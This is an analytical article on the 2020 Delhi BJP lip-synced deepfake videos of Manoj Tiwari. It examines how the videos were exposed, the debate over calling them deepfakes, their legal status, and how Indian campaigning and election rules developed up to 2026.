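The best evidence that the videos were altered is a comparison with the original clip. On 19 February a Twitter user, Gaurav Pandhi, posted the English, Haryanvi and original Hindi versions together. The picture is the same in all three, but The Quint's translation shows that the original speech was on a different subject. Nobody can give three different speeches with exactly the same movements for 44 seconds, so at most one of the recordings can be genuine. Tiwari had released the Hindi one in December.

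The source footage shows what Tiwari was originally talking about, and anyone can compare it with the altered videos without trusting software. A detector only estimates whether a video contains traces of alteration. It may be wrong, and even when it is right, it does not recover the words that the maker removed.

A voter who received both altered videos could have noticed before polling day that the gestures matched, which would have shown that at least one was fake, even without the original. But the party aimed the two versions at different audiences, and few people would have thought to compare them.

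Comparing a video with its source also has limits. It works only if someone finds the source, and failing to find one does not prove that a video is genuine. Comparison also cannot show that the maker used deep learning, since an editor might alter a mouth by hand. The evidence that deep learning was used here is Vishnoi's own description, supported by the Rochester researchers' opinion. Fact-checkers still use comparison. Full Fact's *Video of Donald Trump talking about India and Pakistan is a deepfake* traced a lip-synced clip of Trump to footage that appeared to come from a White House news conference in September 2020.

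### Whether "deepfake" is the right word

Vishnoi had used the word "deepfake" himself when he described the algorithm to Vice. After the criticism began, he rejected the word, telling The Logical Indian that most uses of the technology were pornographic and that "deepfake" should not extend to entertainment or "clean advertising". He argued that film companies used the same methods to dub actors into other languages and nobody called the results deepfakes. He described the Tiwari video as "merely very good lip sync".

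Definitions based on technique do not make this exception. Kaur and colleagues list lip-syncing as a type of deepfake alongside face swaps, whatever its purpose. BOOM likewise separates deepfakes from cheapfakes by whether the maker used AI.

*Examining the Implications of Deepfakes for Election Integrity* (Ranka, Surana and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes deepfakes from other AI-generated images partly by intent, because deepfakes are typically meant to make viewers believe that the content is authentic. This does not help Vishnoi much, because an intent to deceive is different from an intent to harm. He may have meant no harm to Tiwari or the voters, but the videos worked only if viewers believed that Tiwari was speaking. The WhatsApp groups were not warned that the videos had been altered, whereas cinema audiences generally know that a foreign film is dubbed.

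Vishnoi has a better point about the word's connotations. For *Generative Propaganda* (2025), Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues interviewed people who make or combat AI propaganda in India and Taiwan. They found that the term "deepfakes" had an outsized influence on the kinds of misuse that fact-checkers, journalists and officials expected, and therefore on the responses they prioritised. A plainer description can avoid some of those connotations. In a 2024 policy paper, the German Council on Foreign Relations (DGAP) calls the Tiwari case an "AI-generated lip-syncing video".

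A definition that depends on good intentions is also hard to apply when the people involved disagree about what happened. Bakshi eventually claimed that someone had made the Haryanvi video without the party's consent. If he was right, the video might be a deepfake under Vishnoi's definition, but if the party had commissioned it, the same file would not be. Under a definition based on technique, its classification would not depend on whether the party had consented.

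## The dispute over the videos and what later Indian elections showed

### In what sense the case was a first

Deepfakes had appeared in India before the Tiwari videos. Henry Ajder of Deeptrace, an Amsterdam firm that studied deepfakes, said at the time that they had already targeted Indian politicians and journalists, though none had appeared in an election campaign. Vishnoi told The Logical Indian that the technology was first used in India to put journalists' faces into pornographic videos.

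Political deepfakes had also appeared abroad. The Obama video of 2018 and a pair from November 2019, in which the British party leaders Boris Johnson and Jeremy Corbyn endorsed each other, were made as warnings about the technology. Vice noted that in Gabon, the mere belief that a video of President Ali Bongo was a deepfake had contributed to a failed coup. The Delhi case differed because party workers sent voters an unlabelled, fabricated speech by their own leader to win an election.

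ThePrint called the Tiwari videos the "first known instance" of deepfakes in an Indian campaign. The word "known" matters because the public learned about the videos only when the party and the firm talked to a reporter. A party that had done the same thing earlier and kept quiet might never have been caught. The Punjabi deepfake of Kejriwal could have come first, but its date and maker are unknown, so it can't replace the Tiwari videos as the first known instance.

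### The case for a "positive campaign"

Vishnoi told Vice that people had so far used the tool only for "negative or ambush campaigning", whereas his firm's work was a "positive campaign". The distinction is reasonable, since most deepfakes harm the person they show, who never agreed to appear in them. According to Vice, Tiwari's party had approved the words in these videos, which were meant to help him. Politicians also read out speeches that other people write, so it is not unusual for a party to choose its leader's words.

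The script weakens this defence, because much of it accused Kejriwal of cheating voters. The videos flattered Tiwari, but they were attack advertisements by ordinary campaign standards.

Matthew Wright, who directed the cybersecurity centre at the Rochester Institute of Technology, made a better case for the technology. He asked Vice why political leaders should be accessible only to people who can read and have a translation in their language. A dubbed video could reach voters who can't read a leaflet. He called campaign deepfakes potentially positive "as long as there is disclosure", but expected some people to blur the line.

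The unlabelled Tiwari videos did not meet Wright's condition. Nor did they widen access to anything Tiwari had said, since the speech was new.

Much of the Haryanvi video's appeal lay in making Tiwari seem familiar. The Logical Indian objected that viewers came away believing he had taken the trouble to learn their language. A label reading "dubbed voice" would have ruined that appeal, though it would have done the campaign almost no harm if the video had only been meant to inform people. Vishnoi's later view that the video needed a disclaimer therefore implies that the campaign should have given up much of the video's appeal.

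### Fears of normalisation, and doubts about a ban

Tarunima Prabhakar of Tattle, the WhatsApp archive, told Vice that pitching deepfakes as positive "puts the genie out of the bottle". She argued that even if The Ideaz Factory refused harmful work, other firms would find ways to weaponize the technology. Ajder also feared that approved uses would make harmful ones seem normal. Prabhakar further objected that allowing parties only "some forms" of deepfake would give great power to whoever defined those forms.

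The Delhi videos did little to make forgery possible. Forgers do not need a party's permission, lip-sync software was already public, and Vice found people advertising custom deepfakes for as little as $30. The fear of normalisation is more plausible as a claim about campaign customs and business. Once a governing party treats undisclosed synthetic speech as ordinary campaigning, it has a harder time condemning others for using it, and firms have a reason to develop the skill.

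Pratik Sinha of AltNews said no firm should be allowed to sell deepfakes for Indian election campaigns. California had introduced a more limited ban in October 2019, when it outlawed the circulation of deepfakes of politicians within 60 days of an election. Prabhakar shared Sinha's alarm but thought a ban in India would fail, because parties would never openly endorse deepfakes and "shadow firms" would keep making them.

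The Delhi case gives some support to both of them. The party endorsed the technology openly, if only for a day, and a ban might have deterred a firm that wanted publicity. But it might also have led the firm to keep quiet, and then nobody would have found out about the videos.

Other parties told ThePrint they had little interest in deepfakes. Sudhir Yadav, an AAP spokesperson, said his party did not plan to use them but might consider them for some "essential-use case". Rohan Gupta, social media head of the Congress, the main national opposition party, predicted that such messages would fail to connect with voters because they look and feel fabricated.

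### The official response in 2020

In the days after Vice's report, the Election Commission's spokesperson, Sheyphali Sharan, told Chowdhury, "There is no such issue in my knowledge." She said she had "nothing to respond at this stage" when asked about possible abuse of deepfakes in future elections.

Indian law did not mention deepfakes. Pavan Duggal, a cyber lawyer, suggested to ThePrint that Section 66D of the Information Technology Act might apply. It punishes cheating by personation through a computer, but the offence is bailable, which Duggal thought made it a weaker deterrent. The section also fits the case awkwardly because the person imitated would normally complain, and here Tiwari led the organisation that had sent out the video. A prosecutor would probably have had to argue that the imitation cheated the voters.

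Lawyers also pointed to a voluntary code that social media companies had adopted for the 2019 general election. The companies had promised to act on violations that the Commission reported to them, so the code did not help when the Commission was unaware of a violation.

Section 126 of the Representation of the People Act may have applied more directly. It forbids displaying election matter in a polling area during the 48 hours before voting ends. Delhi's polls closed at 6 p.m. on 8 February, so the ban began at 6 p.m. on the 6th. An appeal sent on the 7th to press the lotus button fell within that period. If the party sent the Haryanvi video before 6 p.m. on the 6th, which Bakshi's date allows, the first posting did not break this rule, though people were still sharing the video the next day.

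It is unclear whether the section covered WhatsApp. It refers to displaying matter to the public by cinema, television or similar apparatus, and a message to a closed group is arguably not a public display. But posting one video to thousands of groups looks more like broadcasting than private correspondence. The Election Commission of India's press note *General Elections and bye-elections 2026* (2026) lists social media among the platforms that must observe the silence period, but does not mention private messages. It was also issued six years after the Delhi election, so it does not settle what the law required in 2020.

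Neither the Commission nor the police are known to have penalised anyone over the videos.

### What campaigns did next

The 2024 general election allowed a much larger test of the predictions. Daepp and colleagues began their Indian fieldwork on 3 June 2024, two days after voting ended, and spent a week each in Bangalore, Delhi and Mumbai. Of the study's 72 interviewees, 37 were in India, including political consultants, influencers, advertisers, fact-checkers and journalists. The researchers started with existing contacts and asked interviewees to suggest others.

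They found that Indian campaign teams had commissioned speeches dubbed into other languages and religious greetings in a candidate's synthetic voice. They use the term "auth fakes" for such material when the candidate has authorised it and the use of AI is not obvious. Nilesh Christopher, who first reported the Tiwari story, told them that campaigns were using deepfakes only for voter outreach and political memes, although people had expected a "scorched earth future".

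The use that Vishnoi had advertised became part of Indian campaigning, but the Tiwari videos fit the researchers' category only loosely. Nobody has shown that Tiwari authorised them, and creating a new speech goes further than dubbing an existing one.

The interviews also bear on Prabhakar's doubt about bans, because several Indian creators said that fear of the law had limited what they made. Divyendra Singh Jadoun, who runs a synthetic media company, said he stopped making deepfakes for a while after a scandal over a fake video of the actress Rashmika Mandanna. He later put a visible watermark on his work. Another consultant, Ritwick Shrivastav, said he deliberately made an AI image of a candidate cartoonish and that it still got its message across. So disclosure does not always make propaganda ineffective, although a cartoon does not depend on viewers mistaking it for a recording.

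These accounts are less reliable because the people giving them were describing their own restraint. A firm that made covert forgeries would have been less likely to accept an interview, and the study did not measure how much of each kind of material circulated.

WhatsApp data suggest that AI content was rare. Garimella, in *Generative AI and Political Discourse*, analysed data that about 400 users in three villages had donated from more than 1,000 groups. He found that fewer than a dozen of roughly 2,000 items WhatsApp had marked "forwarded many times" between August and October 2023, or under 0.6 per cent, were made with generative AI. During the 2024 election he put the share at "maybe 1%" of the content his team had seen, according to BusinessWorld's *‘Cheapfakes’, not deepfakes, spread election lies in India*.

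The village figures come from a convenience sample collected before the election. The method would also have been poor at finding a video like Tiwari's, because it selected messages that had already spread very widely, while a party can send a dubbed appeal directly to the groups it wants to reach. The coding was manual, so a convincing lip-sync could have passed as real footage, as Tiwari's did at AltNews. The low count is good evidence that AI did not dominate viral content in those villages, but weaker evidence that authorised deepfakes were rare.

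Garimella argued that the BJP's strength was its distribution network rather than any new way of making content. That seems right for 2020 too, because many people could have made a lip-synced video of Tiwari but few could have posted it to thousands of groups.

The Deepfakes Analysis Unit, which examines suspicious clips that the public sends to its tipline, saw a similar pattern in the 2024 election. It reported through the World Economic Forum (2024) that it had seen relatively few deepfakes, but more videos with synthetic soundtracks and many cheapfakes. Putting a new soundtrack on real footage is close to what The Ideaz Factory had done.

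State elections soon brought more hostile uses. *Synthetic Media in Elections and Politics in India* (Waghre, 2026) reports that the BJP's official account posted supposedly leaked audio on the eve of polling in Maharashtra in November 2024. The recordings appeared to implicate several people, including a member of a rival party, in a scam. Two fact-checking organisations judged that at least three of the clips were probably AI-generated. The posts were still up in January 2026, and Waghre found no public sign that the Commission had acted.

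During 2025, official BJP accounts, including the Delhi unit's, repeatedly posted AI-generated material attacking Muslims and Congress leaders, and few if any of the posts carried the required labels. The BJP's opponents also used AI against Modi, including in a fabricated video in which his late mother criticised him. Personalised AI outreach appeared in that year's Bihar election.

The only official count for the state elections of spring 2026 covers every kind of unlawful or disruptive social media post, so it can't be used to estimate the number of deepfakes. The Election Commission of India said that authorities had acted on more than 11,000 such posts between 15 March and 19 April.

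Researchers disagree about why there were so few harmful deepfakes in 2024. Daepp and colleagues attribute this to fear of legal trouble and damaged reputations. Waghre thinks parties lacked the tools and capacity rather than the will, and notes that no party answered a public appeal in February 2024 to renounce deceptive synthetic media. Parties' output grew more hostile in 2025 as the tools improved, which supports Waghre's explanation of their behaviour. Small firms and influencers may still behave as Daepp and colleagues describe, since they have more to lose from a police case than a governing party does.

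The order of events matches what Prabhakar and Ajder feared. A party used an authorised deepfake in 2020, such material was an established campaign service by 2024, and official party accounts were posting hostile fakes soon afterwards. But much the same could have happened without the Delhi videos, because voice cloning became cheap in those years and Indian parties already wanted to address voters in many languages. The criticism in 2020 may even have delayed some campaigns' use of deepfakes, given how quickly Bakshi backed away. Showing that the Tiwari videos caused later use would require more direct evidence, such as testimony from consultants who copied them or a record of the clients the videos brought in.

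### Would today's rules have covered the videos?

The Election Commission of India first gave parties instructions on deepfakes during the 2024 election, after the Delhi High Court asked it to consider a petition on the subject. In a press note of 6 May, *ECI directs responsible and ethical use of social media platforms* (2024), it told parties not to publish or circulate deepfake audio or video. They had to remove any such content within three hours of learning of it and warn the person responsible. The note makes no exception for deepfakes of a party's own leader, so the instruction would have covered the Tiwari videos if WhatsApp groups count as social media. The three-hour rule would have achieved little, because someone would have had to notice the fake first, and deleting a message from a group does not remove the copies that members have forwarded.

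In January 2025 the Commission told parties to label AI-generated campaign material prominently, according to Storyboard18's *ECI cracks down on Deepfakes, mandates labeling of AI generated election campaign*. Both Tiwari videos would have needed a label under that instruction.

The October 2025 instructions are stricter and would have covered the videos most clearly. A label must fill at least 10 per cent of the visible area, and the caption or metadata must name whoever generated the content. Business Today's *ECI mandates clear labelling of AI-generated content in political campaigns* also reports a ban on misleading voters by misrepresenting a person's identity, appearance or voice without consent. Under this clause, a labelled video would have been acceptable if Tiwari himself had agreed to it, but might not have been if only his party had. Storyboard18 reported that parties must also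 keep records of their AI material, including timestamps and details of the creator. Such a record from February 2020 could have settled much of the argument over who ordered the videos.

The central government regulates platforms separately. Its amended IT Rules took effect on 20 February 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content*. They apply to computer-generated or computer-altered audio and video that appears authentic. Raghuvanshi's summary on the website LatestLaws lists exclusions for routine editing and accessibility tools used in good faith. A faithful, openly dubbed translation might arguably qualify for the accessibility exclusion, but a video altered to show Tiwari giving a new speech would not.

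Platforms must label permitted synthetic content and remove unlawful content within three hours of a valid order. The largest must also ask users to declare synthetic material and check that the declarations are accurate, according to the law firm Nishith Desai Associates. Singh's *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content* (2026) notes that a draft required labels to cover 10 per cent of the picture, but the final version requires only a "prominent" label. The 10 per cent minimum therefore applies to parties but not to platforms. Singh's article describes the three-hour deadline as a proposal, but IANS's *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes; mandates faster takedown* (2026) reports that a minister told parliament on 6 August that it was already in force.

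The Tiwari videos would meet the definition in these rules, but WhatsApp could not have enforced the rules as a public video site can, because encryption prevents it from checking a user's declaration against the video. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that labelling and fact-checking "have nothing to attach to" on such services, which is why India's main restraint there has been the limit on forwarding. For a video like Tiwari's, the party's duty to label it before sending therefore matters most. The unlabelled posts of 2025 suggest that parties feel little pressure to comply even in public, where anyone can check.

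### The Delhi BJP's complaint of November 2026

On 23 November 2026, a delegation led by the Delhi BJP's president, Harsh Malhotra, complained to the police about an altered video of Nitin Nabin, the party's national president, who had spoken in Chandigarh the day before. Malhotra said that someone had used AI to make Nabin appear to comment on China, Pakistan and an Indian fighter aircraft, according to IANS's *Delhi BJP files police complaint over distorted video of Nitin Nabin* (2026). The delegation asked for a forensic examination and for the accounts behind the video to be identified. The next day, IANS's *Delhi Police lodge case over AI-generated video of BJP chief Nitin Nabin* (2026) reported that the police cyber unit had registered a case. No forensic result had appeared by then, so the claim that AI was involved still rested on the party's word.

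Malhotra argued that freedom of expression does not protect people who fabricate a speech in a leader's name and circulate it as genuine. The same party unit had circulated such a speech in Tiwari's name in 2020. The Nabin video was apparently hostile and the party had no part in it, whereas the Tiwari videos served the party's campaign. But Malhotra objected that the public heard statements Nabin "never made", and voters in Delhi had been misled in the same way. To condemn the Nabin video and still defend the Tiwari ones, the party would have to argue that Tiwari consented, and he is not on record as having done so.
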